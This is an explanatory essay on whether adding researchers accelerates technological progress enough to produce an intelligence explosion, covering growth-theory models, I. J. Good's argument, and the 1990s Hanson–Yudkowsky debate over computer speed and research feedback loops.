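# Whether more researchers speed up technological progress enough to cause an intelligence explosion

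## What it means for progress to feed on itself

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which thinking machines do the research that improves thinking machines, so their abilities grow faster and faster. The idea is a special case of an older one about technology in general. Researchers find new technology, and some of it (cheap printing, antibiotics, computers, the farm machinery that frees people for other work) gives the world more researchers or makes existing ones more productive, so they find the next technology sooner. There is little doubt that this feedback loop exists, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that most technologies arguably take part in one. People disagree about whether extra researchers speed up progress enough for the loop to accelerate, or whether each round adds less than the one before.

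### The premises of the argument

The case for acceleration rests on four premises.

1. More researchers, or abler ones, find new ideas faster.
2. Some of those ideas increase the number or the ability of researchers.
3. The gain from each round of ideas more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding the next ones.
4. Nothing else holds the process back for long.

Premises 1 and 2 create a feedback loop, and premise 3 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Researchers tend to take the easy ideas first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares them to someone fishing a pond without restocking it. Suppose that each 10 percent improvement in technology yields 10 percent more research effort (the amount of work that goes into finding new ideas), but that the next 10 percent improvement takes 20 percent more work. Each step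 then takes about 9 percent longer than the last, so progress slows down even though premises 1 and 2 hold throughout. If the next improvement takes only 5 percent more work, each step is shorter than the last and progress accelerates.

Premise 4 covers the other inputs to research: laboratories, chips, energy, data and waiting time. An input is a bottleneck if it grows slowly and the fast-growing inputs cannot replace it.

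A nuclear reactor has a similar threshold, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses one to explain the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though he says he is not arguing from the analogy. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a leading defender of the view that a machine could improve itself very fast. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, ran at an average of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each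 round takes as well as on the gain per round.

### Three things that "faster progress" can mean

Suppose a country doubles its number of researchers and technology then improves faster. Growth could follow at least three paths. The table compares them with a baseline in which an index of technology starts at 100 and grows by 10 percent per period. In all three cases, growth rises to 20 percent in the first period. Under a level effect, it then returns to 10 percent. Under a permanently higher growth rate, it stays at 20 percent. In the last column, it rises by ten percentage points each period, reaching 60 percent in the fifth.

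| Period | No change | Level effect | Permanently higher growth rate | Growth rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 144 | 156 |
| 3 | 133 | 145 | 173 | 218 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 207 | 328 |
| 5 | 161 | 176 | 249 | 524 |

The three altered columns are identical after one period. A burst of progress, on its own, therefore does not reveal which future has begun.

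A level effect leaves technology permanently further ahead (9 percent, in the table), but its growth rate returns to what it was. Many growth models give this result when a country moves more people into research. In the simulations of *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a permanent rise in the research share of the labour force lifts growth at first, sometimes by a lot, before growth returns to its old path. A temporary rise in research funding produces a temporary rise in technology growth, followed by a matching dip. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, describes a family of models in which standard policies have "level effects instead of growth effects". A level effect can still be large, and it can take many years to appear in full.

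A permanently higher growth rate is a stronger result. The usual precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year (Trammell and Korinek, 2020, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes how AI might do the same. If AI makes research depend more on capital, meaning computers and equipment, without weakening the contribution of scientists too much, then discoveries raise output, and the extra output pays for more research capital. This feedback permanently raises the growth rate, but it doesn't cause an explosion because the new rate is steady.

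Only the last column shows the growth the argument depends on. Producing that growth requires all four premises to hold and keep holding, since a loop that accelerates for a while can still run into a bottleneck later.

### Doubling times and singularities

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially, and its doubling time stays the same. It doubles in 35 years at 2 percent a year, in a little over seven at 10 percent, and in less than three at 30 percent. Exponential growth can therefore be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years.

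In super-exponential growth, the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the right-hand column of the table, the first doubling takes about 2.7 periods and the second takes 1.7.

Some super-exponential processes reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which the philosopher Toby Ord retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In his example, machine researchers take over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In a model by Nick Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, intelligence has doubled after 7.5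 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this literally. A model with a singularity can fit a long period of rapid growth and then fail before the critical date, when a limit whose effect was too small to notice at first becomes dominant. In a well-known 1960 model, for example, world population reached infinity by 2026, but actual population growth slowed. A rising growth rate also does not imply a singularity. If some measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually overtake every exponential but still be finite on every date. The table's last column shows this kind of growth.

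Ord adds the question of how long one trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. If that time has a minimum, however short, only finitely many trips fit before any given date. A singularity is then impossible no matter how much each trip adds, though growth can still be super-exponential. Ord thinks a minimum is likely, which makes acceleration without a singularity the more plausible form of an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for a singularity and otherwise speak of "self-sustaining acceleration". The wider sense, which covers both, is more useful here because a thousandfold gain in a few years would matter with or without a singularity.

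### How economists measure technology

Technology has no natural unit, so economists infer it from output. The simplest measure of productivity is output per hour of work, but this rises both when workers get better methods and when they merely get more machines. Total factor productivity is an attempt to remove the effect of having more machines. It is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Capital's share in rich countries has long been about a third, according to Trammell and Korinek.

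Suppose that in a year output and capital each grow by 3 percent and hours worked grow by 1 percent. Capital growth, with a weight of one third, contributes 1 percentage point to output growth, and labour growth, with a weight of two thirds, contributes about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are productivity growth. Economists attribute much of that remainder to ideas, which, unlike machines, any number of people can use at once without leaving less for others. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on AI and growth, gives the chain rule in calculus as an example.

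The remainder is an imperfect measure of progress because it includes errors in the other figures and misses discoveries that have not yet affected anything people buy. Still, most of the evidence on whether researchers speed up progress comes from measures like this or from narrower ones, such as chip speed.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good applied this feedback loop to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided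 that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument only works if each new machine can design a better one and the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If a machine with an ability of 100 designs one of 110, which designs one of 115, which designs one of 117.5, and each later gain is again half the previous one, then every machine designs a better machine, as Good required, but none gets past 120. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing assumption, that an increase in the designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. This is another form of premise 3, and it is an empirical claim. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good and add that a bottleneck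 could also break the loop.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, since an economy can grow much faster without anyone in it being more intelligent than before. His example is a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run copies of human minds and the world economy comes to double within months, though no mind surpasses the ablest existing human. Good's claim is about minds that do surpass ours and use their greater intelligence to improve their own design. Ord describes an intermediate case, which he calls a labour explosion, in which research makes machine workers cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but no more intelligent. Premise 1 covers both labour explosions and intelligence explosions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

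Intelligence is also harder to measure than output. For example, a chess player's Elo rating is a logarithmic measure of the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by those odds. Whether growth in ability is "accelerating" can therefore depend on the scale, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Many recent models use efficiency instead, meaning the amount of machine work that a given stock of chips can do, which avoids this problem.

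### Why people are the slow part of the loop

For most of history, more ideas led to more output, including food, which let people raise more children. The larger population then produced more ideas. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes this loop in a report on explosive growth. By the report's figures, the world economy's annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. The older figures are uncertain, but this acceleration is what such a loop would produce.

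Around 1880, the link from higher output to more people broke because families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. Birth rates have continued to fall. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, but Jones reports 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. He calculates that if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year while ideas keep getting harder to find, living standards will level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's.

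A society can still add researchers by sending a larger share of its people into research, but that share cannot pass 100 percent. The human loop is also slow, because a discovery made this year that leads to more births will not produce a trained scientist for some 25 or 30 years. Progress also has only a weak effect on researchers' ability. Schools, instruments and computers help, but as Yudkowsky observes, no past invention has let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

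Machine researchers would change both of these things. The later edition (2023) of Trammell and Korinek's survey explains that capital accumulates along with output, while labour does not. A country that doubles its output can build twice as many factories, but it cannot build workers to staff them. A trained AI system is a file, and anyone with enough chips can run another copy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from a careers-advice charity, describes several feedback loops that could follow. Better software would let the same chips run more researchers, revenue from their work would buy more chips, and robots could eventually build the factories. Ord puts the generation time at months for a new training method and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

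For the software loop, 80,000 Hours reduces premise 3 to whether doubling research effort on AI software, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the software's quality. This could in principle be measured. If it does, each doubling of machine researchers leads to the next, until some other limit intervenes. The ability to copy machine researchers does not guarantee this result. Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, whereas automating research alone may leave the growth rate bounded.

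## The dispute of the 1990s over researchers and computer speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in the 1990s that computer speed would become infinite four years after machines took over the research that improves it. He made the calculation in a web essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", which he announced in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), a post to the Extropians mailing list for people who expected technology to transform human life. Robin Hanson also wrote there, and had already been arguing against this kind of feedback for some months.

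### The calculation and its premise

Computer speed in the 1990s doubled roughly every two years. List members called this trend Moore's law, although strictly the law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quotes a passage from the essay in which machine researchers as able as human ones double computer speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months. This series, which Solomonoff had also used in 1985, adds up to four years.

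The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thinking, however fast computers have become. Billy Brown, another list member, questioned a similar assumption about machines that raise their own intelligence. Brown (1998) wrote in *RE: Challenge of Design Complexity* that you can't tell from one improvement of 1 percent how hard the next will be, since it could be 10 percent harder, 0.5 percent harder or no harder at all. Hanson (1998) replied that this had been his own point.

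The argument does not require every doubling to take the same amount of thinking, though. The table shows what happens to the series if each doubling takes more thinking than the one before.

| Thinking needed, compared with the previous doubling | Calendar years for the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
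| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2.5 times as much | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | Progress slows down |

The threshold is a factor of two because the researchers become twice as fast with each doubling of computer speed. If each doubling is less than twice as hard as the one before, it takes less time.

Yudkowsky wrote the model as an equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He assumes that computer speed, s, grows exponentially with the thinking time that has passed for the researchers, y, so s = e^y in suitable units. If the researchers run on the computers they design, their thinking time passes at the rate s, which gives dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity when the calendar time t reaches the constant C. If a doubling takes two years of thinking, C is about 2.9 years. This is less than the four years it would take if the researchers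 sped up only after each doubling, because here they speed up continuously.

He points out that human researchers take an hour to do an hour of thinking, so the historical record fits equally well whether computer speed depends on calendar time or on thinking time. But the number of researchers also grew over that period. If doublings kept coming every two years only because more and more people worked on them, a fixed group of machines would probably need more than two years of thinking time for each new doubling. The original calculation is open to this objection because it assumes a single group of researchers. The 2008 version avoids it by running the whole economy on its own chips, so that the workforce also keeps growing in the speeded-up time.

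### A growing workforce and a steady doubling time

Hanson called the calculation the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. His reply of 18 September 1998 mixes up doubling times and doubling rates. Faster progress means a shorter doubling time, but in the original post he wrote that hardware doubling times "have tracked" the growth of population, that doubling times around 1700 were "near zero", and that twice as many researchers would not cause "a doubling of the hardware doubling time". All three are the reverse of what he needed. The corrected text, in a selection of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), has "have not tracked", "very long" and "a halving". Even there, he describes a model in which the doubling time is proportional to the computing power devoted to research, when it should be inversely proportional. He also objects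 that doubling times "have not increased" in proportion to the workforce, where he must mean doubling rates.

Hanson was unsure whether the calculation depended on the thinking of all humanity or only on that of people in hardware research, so he objected to both versions. With those slips corrected, his objection to the first is that humanity grew for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve at all, and then tripled after 1930 without a matching fall in hardware doubling times. This refutes the first version, which was never very plausible because, as Damien Sullivan noted in the same exchange, most human thought goes into things like seeing, talking and surviving office politics.

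The version about hardware researchers is more serious. Hanson said that half a century of growth in their numbers had not shortened doubling times in proportion. He had no figures and asked whether anyone else did; economists have since compiled some. He had made the case more fully in *Re: What is Intelligence?* (1996), where he wrote that over about four decades the computer industry had doubled many times and computers had become far easier to get, yet their cost and speed had improved at a roughly constant rate.

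Hanson gave two explanations for why computer progress had not sped up as the number of researchers grew. Extra researchers may make little difference, or they may make a real difference that "the computer design problem slowly getting harder" roughly cancels. If the first explanation is right, more research effort does not produce faster progress, so the feedback loop needed for an intelligence explosion never starts.

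The second allows for an explosion. Suppose the workforce grew by 10 percent a year while speed doubled every two years. Each doubling then took 21 percent more work than the last, far less than the factor of two in the table. Machine researchers facing the same rise in difficulty would reach infinite speed after about five years instead of four. This calculation assumes that doubling a researcher's thinking speed is equivalent to adding a second researcher, and it ignores experiments and factories that stay slow, so it overstates how fast the loop would run. Still, a steady doubling time does not refute Yudkowsky by itself. A lot depends on whether the workforce grew by more or less than a factor of two for each doubling of computer speed, and neither man knew which.

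Hanson also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. He was probably right, and Yudkowsky himself later wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. But progress would accelerate even if the doubling time fell by less than half. If twice the research effort cut it from 24 months to 18, and every later doubling of effort had the same proportional effect, successive doublings of computer speed would take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years, as in the second row of the table. The objection therefore counts against the four-year date more than against the acceleration.

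In his example of 1700, putting crowds of people into computer research would have achieved very little, since nobody had transistors, electrical engineering or the physics behind them. The example shows that a field can lack prerequisites that extra people cannot supply quickly, so it bears mainly on the premise that nothing else holds progress back. It is less relevant to the effect of faster researchers. The calculation is about researchers who do many years of work in a short calendar time, and scholars of 1700 who could have done 250 years of science in a decade might well have reached the transistor, if their workshops and instruments had kept pace.

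### Why firms did not hire more researchers

Hanson's most economics-based argument appeared before Yudkowsky's essay, in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996). He was replying to Dan Clemmensen, a list member who expected a computer-based intelligence to improve its own hardware and software in a rapid feedback process. Hanson wrote that if the pace of progress were very sensitive to the number of researchers, firms would hire many more of them, and that if it were very sensitive to researchers' IQ, firms would pay a higher premium for high IQs.

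The argument is that if more researchers sped up progress much, firms would already have hired them. But a firm hires according to what it can earn from a discovery, and the discovery may be worth far more to everyone else. Suppose another chip designer costs $200,000 a year and brings forward improvements worth $1 million to computer users. If rivals copy the design and competition pushes prices down, the firm might keep only $100,000 of that value, so it would not hire the designer. Firms could therefore stop hiring even when more researchers would speed up progress considerably. Competing firms may also hire too many researchers in order to take business from each other.

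Extreme sensitivity to the number of researchers looks easier to rule out, but even the argument against it is shaky on Hanson's own account of progress. If a firm could halve the time to its next chip by doubling its staff, it would soon be a generation ahead of its rivals, and few managers would pass that up. But Hanson thought progress depended on many small improvements across the whole economy. If so, no single firm could have doubled the research effort that mattered, because most of it took place elsewhere.

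Hiring decisions also show only whether another researcher is worth the going salary, while Clemmensen was asking about machine researchers, who might cost much less. A firm that turns down a designer at $200,000 might hire a hundred at $2,000 each. So the argument is decent evidence that extra researchers brought no enormous private profit in the 1990s, but weak evidence about what a large increase in research effort across the industry would have done.

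Hanson explained the hiring he observed by arguing that good ideas are plentiful and that "the big expense is doing the grunge work of trying them out". In his view, intelligence helps a little in picking the best ones, and the amount of testing depends on the size of the world market for computers. This claim about bottlenecks may be the most lasting part of the post. If the grunge work is mostly programming and analysis, machine researchers could do it too, but if it is mostly building prototypes and running production lines, faster thinkers would spend much of their time waiting.

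### Whether abler engineers had already made a difference

The premise concerns the ability of researchers as well as their number. In his October 1996 post, Hanson pointed out that computer companies could have kept their research staffs at the original size and filled them with "the IQ cream of the crop", but hired many more people instead. He concluded that IQ differences of that size do not matter much for the rate of progress.

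Their choice suggests that a large team was worth more to them than a small team of the very cleverest. But they were comparing people with people, so it is little evidence about a machine far outside the human range, which Yudkowsky thought was the interesting case. He wrote that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but cannot do in four years what a human does in one. Hanson had anticipated that reply and asked at what IQ the effect was supposed to begin, given that nobody had yet observed it, but he got no number.

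In 1998 he returned to the subject of ability, citing the Flynn effect, the large rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. He argued that people had become better at the tests as the world learned better ways to think and teach, but that scores had risen at a steady rate. He said computers and communications had likewise made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, because "their design tasks got harder".

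IQ scores are an imperfect measure of the ability to design chips, so the rise in scores may overstate how much more capable engineers became. Better tools are stronger evidence, since an engineer with a computer can clearly do more than one with a slide rule. Together, the higher scores and better tools suggest that engineers did become more capable, but that growing difficulty offset the gain. This is relevant to the premise that each round of progress adds enough ability to complete the harder round that follows. The gain may still have mattered, because Moore's law might have slowed without it.

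Yudkowsky (1998) answered in December that all of Hanson's examples involve "roughly constant intelligence" and "a total lack of positive feedback". He wrote that rising IQ scores improve brains but not evolution, the process that designed brains, and that Moore's law improves hardware and chip-design tools but not the designers' brains. If technology did improve the designers, each gain in intelligence would let them see further improvements they could not have thought of before.

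Yudkowsky had a point about the missing connection. Faster chips had done little to make chip designers think faster or better, so the history of computing mostly shows how research affects technology, and much less about how a feedback loop between the two would behave. "Total lack" goes too far, since he mentions the design tools himself. His reply also doesn't address the difficulty of the problems. Whatever made the later doublings harder for people would presumably make them harder for machines too, unless greater intelligence keeps leading to easier methods. Yudkowsky asserted that it would, but offered no measurement.

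Hanson (1998), in *Re: Challenge of Design Complexity*, called this a theory of a "magic something else". He argued that IQ, knowledge, communication and design aids had all improved, but none of them counted as the intelligence that was supposed to start the explosion. Yudkowsky (1998) replied by imagining Neanderthals who make the same complaint. Their skulls have grown and their tools have become sharper, so they see no reason to believe in some further thing called sentience, but the Cro-Magnons come anyway.

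The comparison is a good reason not to assume that the usual measures capture everything important about minds. But the Cro-Magnons did not design their own brains, so their arrival is at best an example of a large gain from greater ability. It does not show how much of that gain a designer could apply to the next redesign.

### Using computers and running on them

Several people on the list thought the loop already existed in a modest form. Sullivan described how engineers use one chip to design a faster one, which helps them design a faster one still. He doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, at least not in two years. He agreed that the next step was to hand over more of the thinking to computers, but asked why the result would be explosive instead of exponential.

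*Sustained Strong Recursion* contains Yudkowsky's best answer, a thought experiment about Intel's engineers. If they had computers from ten years in the past or future, he would expect the doubling time in Moore's law to change only slightly, from 18 months to perhaps 19 or 17, because the computing power on their desks is not what limits them. In the second scenario, the engineers and everyone else in the economy are uploads, meaning human minds copied into software, and run on the chips the engineers make. With chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 2⁶ = 64 times as fast in calendar time. Even a stall in chip design that lasted ten years for the engineers would then last about eight weeks for an outside observer.

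The experiment explains why decades of better computers might not have accelerated progress even if machine researchers would. Yudkowsky admits that its first half rests on a guess. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on hardware from 1998, and Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of the old machines could do it. The second half assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the minds. He called the scenario unrealistic and used it only to illustrate strong feedback. In the comments, Hanson replied that a loop of factors that encourage one another need not accelerate, and that the model leaves out the usual items in "even the simplest standard growth models".

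Yudkowsky had already been similarly frank about the four-year series on the day Hanson criticised it. *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Yudkowsky, 1998) described the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He wrote that nothing justified assuming that doublings would continue forever or that machines would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still considered the series pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and better, rather than just faster, thinking. It is therefore unfair to treat the series as his forecast, but his reply also left the list without a worked argument for the forecast he did hold.

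### How fast, and measured how

Hanson had hoped to get such an argument from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term "singularity". In his 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and much faster progress afterwards. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations even faster would bring another such jump. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, received 13 comments and then opened the discussion to the whole list for two weeks in September 1998.

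Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) he defended two objections. First, progress had accelerated greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while the speed of the human brain, the processor at the time, had not changed. Second, processors had become far faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that computers were still too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then, if computing power kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be about two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

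The two objections work well against the claim that progress is simply proportional to processor speed, but Finney's reply considerably weakens the second. Hanson's answer to Finney also assumes that computing power would keep growing at the old rate after computers had taken over most of the thinking, which is the point in dispute. Even his supposedly modest result would be startling, since an economy that grows by 3 percent a year takes more than twenty years to double.

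In a reply included in the selection by Finney and colleagues, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years and that the progress it brought would be harder to understand. He still thought a very fast transition was the most likely outcome. Hanson gave up on him, complaining that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about speed.

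In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson made the same demand of Yudkowsky, asking for precise meanings of "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also objected to phrases such as a billion times human power, since machines already beat people at arithmetic by similar margins. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn from solving real problems, and the speed of change by economic growth. Yudkowsky had said he neither knew nor cared about very rapid world economic growth. He expected a superintelligence, which might exist before any statistician noticed a change in output.

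When Yudkowsky did give times, they were precise, but he gave little support for them. In his reply of 18 September, he wrote that with a brain's worth of computing power and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a machine of more than human scientific ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. In December, he argued from prehistory that since the period before modern intelligence had lasted three million years and the present one fifty thousand, the next would last "a few weeks at the most". The present period is shorter than the previous one by a factor of 60, and another reduction of that size would give a period of about 830 years.

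Despite his objections, Hanson accepted in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* that uploads and artificial intelligences would improve their own hardware and software, and that the productivity of mental labour would rise faster than ever before. He expected this to produce "just a faster growth rate", without the continuing acceleration that Clemmensen and Yudkowsky predicted.

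## How growth theory connects researchers to the pace of progress

Hanson suggested that computer speed may have doubled steadily either because extra researchers add little, or because they add a lot but the problems get harder. Growth economists put both effects into one equation, with a separate exponent for each. They can use it to calculate how quickly problems would have to get harder to stop a feedback loop from accelerating.

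### Why ideas differ from other goods

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use them at once. Most other goods are rival. For example, a thousand workers need a thousand computers (Jones 2024, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*).

Paul Romer built a theory of growth on the difference. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. With one factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year. To make twice as many, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also doubles the hours spent on the design and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it has doubled every input and produces three times as much storage. Economists use the term increasing returns to scale when output rises by a larger proportion than inputs, and this is why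 a larger population can be richer per person.

A skill is rival, unlike a design. It costs as much to teach addition to a second person as to the first. Each person has a limited number of years to learn, and their skills are lost when they die. Designs outlive their inventors and cost almost nothing to copy, so a society can accumulate them without limit.

Romer's theory gives another reason why firms might hire too few researchers. A patent on a widget stops competitors from making widgets, but they can still read the patent and learn something that helps them design a "wodget". The widget's inventor earns nothing from that help, so in Romer's model too few people end up in research.

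### The idea production function

The equation that links researchers to progress is called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^φ

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year.
- S is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the general productivity of research. Its value depends on the units.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of more simultaneous research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much, for instance because some of them duplicate each other's work.
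- φ (phi) is the effect of existing technology on the search for more.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the Jones law of motion, after Charles Jones. Economists first applied it to the productivity of whole economies, and later to computer hardware, farming and medicine.

If φ is 0, existing technology neither helps nor hinders research, and a fixed group of researchers adds the same amount of technology every year. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, as calculus and computers have done. If φ is negative, easy discoveries are running out faster than new tools can compensate.

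Growth is a percentage, though, so what matters is the gain relative to the technology that already exists. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ · S^λ / A^(1−φ)

For any φ below 1, even a positive one, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed group of researchers produces slower and slower growth. If φ = 0.5 and technology has quadrupled, the same researchers add twice as much each year as before, but to a total four times as large, so the growth rate has halved. When economists write that ideas are getting harder to find, they usually mean that a given growth rate takes more and more research, which does not imply that today's researchers achieve less in a year than their predecessors did.

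The two exponents combine into a single number, r = λ/(1−φ), the returns to research effort. When research effort grows steadily, technology doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### Steady growth from a growing workforce

Romer's model is the case in which λ and φ both equal 1, so the growth rate is δ · S. Romer measured S by human capital, meaning the education and training of the people who do research, rather than by a head count. If a country doubles its research workforce, its growth rate doubles and stays doubled for as long as the larger workforce remains.

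This result depends heavily on φ being exactly 1. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose φ = 1 because it made the algebra convenient and because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He noted that if they did shrink, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow, and that only evidence could settle whether this was happening.

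Romer also kept the workforce constant. If S grows while φ is 1, the growth rate of technology rises with it, so technology grows super-exponentially even though the extra researchers don't come from technology. A research workforce that expanded by 4 percent a year would double the growth rate about every 18 years. Under this model, growth should already have been explosive in the twentieth century.

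Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared Romer's equation with historical data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan it more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase in researchers would have raised annual growth from 2 percent to 10 percent. But productivity growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan.

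Jones also looked at a longer period. An economist in 1929 who fitted a constant growth rate to American income per person since 1880, and extended the line to 1987, would have overestimated income in 1987 by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterward, despite more schooling and far more research.

These averages are imprecise because growth varies a lot from year to year. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, he could not rule out that average growth had risen by as much as 1.88 percentage points. But even this would only have doubled the growth rate, and Romer's equation requires an increase several times as large. Counting researchers country by country might also be wrong, since ideas cross borders. Jones replied that the number of researchers had risen steeply in all four countries, so the problem remains when they are counted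 together.

His remedy was to let φ be less than 1. For growth to be steady, the numerator and denominator in the growth-rate formula have to rise at the same pace. If research effort grows at rate n, the numerator S^λ grows at rate λn. If technology grows at rate g, the denominator grows at (1−φ)g. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/(1−φ) = r · n

For example, if λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, then r is 1.5, and a workforce growing by 2 percent a year makes technology grow by 3 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, technology keeps improving, but its growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

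The companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), builds this change into Romer's model. People still choose to do research, and technology still comes from their work, but the long-run growth rate depends on factors set outside the model, mainly population growth. In this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth theory, a research subsidy affects the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

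### Other explanations for the missing acceleration

Jones's evidence refutes the combination λ = 1 and φ = 1. φ could be below 1, but Trammell and Korinek explain that it could also be 1 if λ were close to zero. Technology would then grow steadily whatever the size of the research workforce, perhaps because researchers have to run experiments one after another and most extra people would be waiting for results. This is Hanson's first explanation, in which extra researchers make little difference.

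In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, the economist Alwyn Young proposed another change to the theory. A larger market attracts more research, but some of it goes into creating more varieties of similar products. If each variety needs its own researchers to keep improving it, total research can rise greatly without making the typical product improve any faster.

In another group of models, the profit from inventing limits growth. An inventor makes money only until someone else invents something better. If discoveries came faster and faster, that period would shrink towards zero, and firms would stop paying for research before growth could explode. Trammell and Korinek note that adding machine researchers might not raise growth at all in such models, because a shortage of researchers isn't what limits it. Machines that did research would matter more in semi-endogenous theory, where they would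 remove the shortage of researchers that holds growth back.

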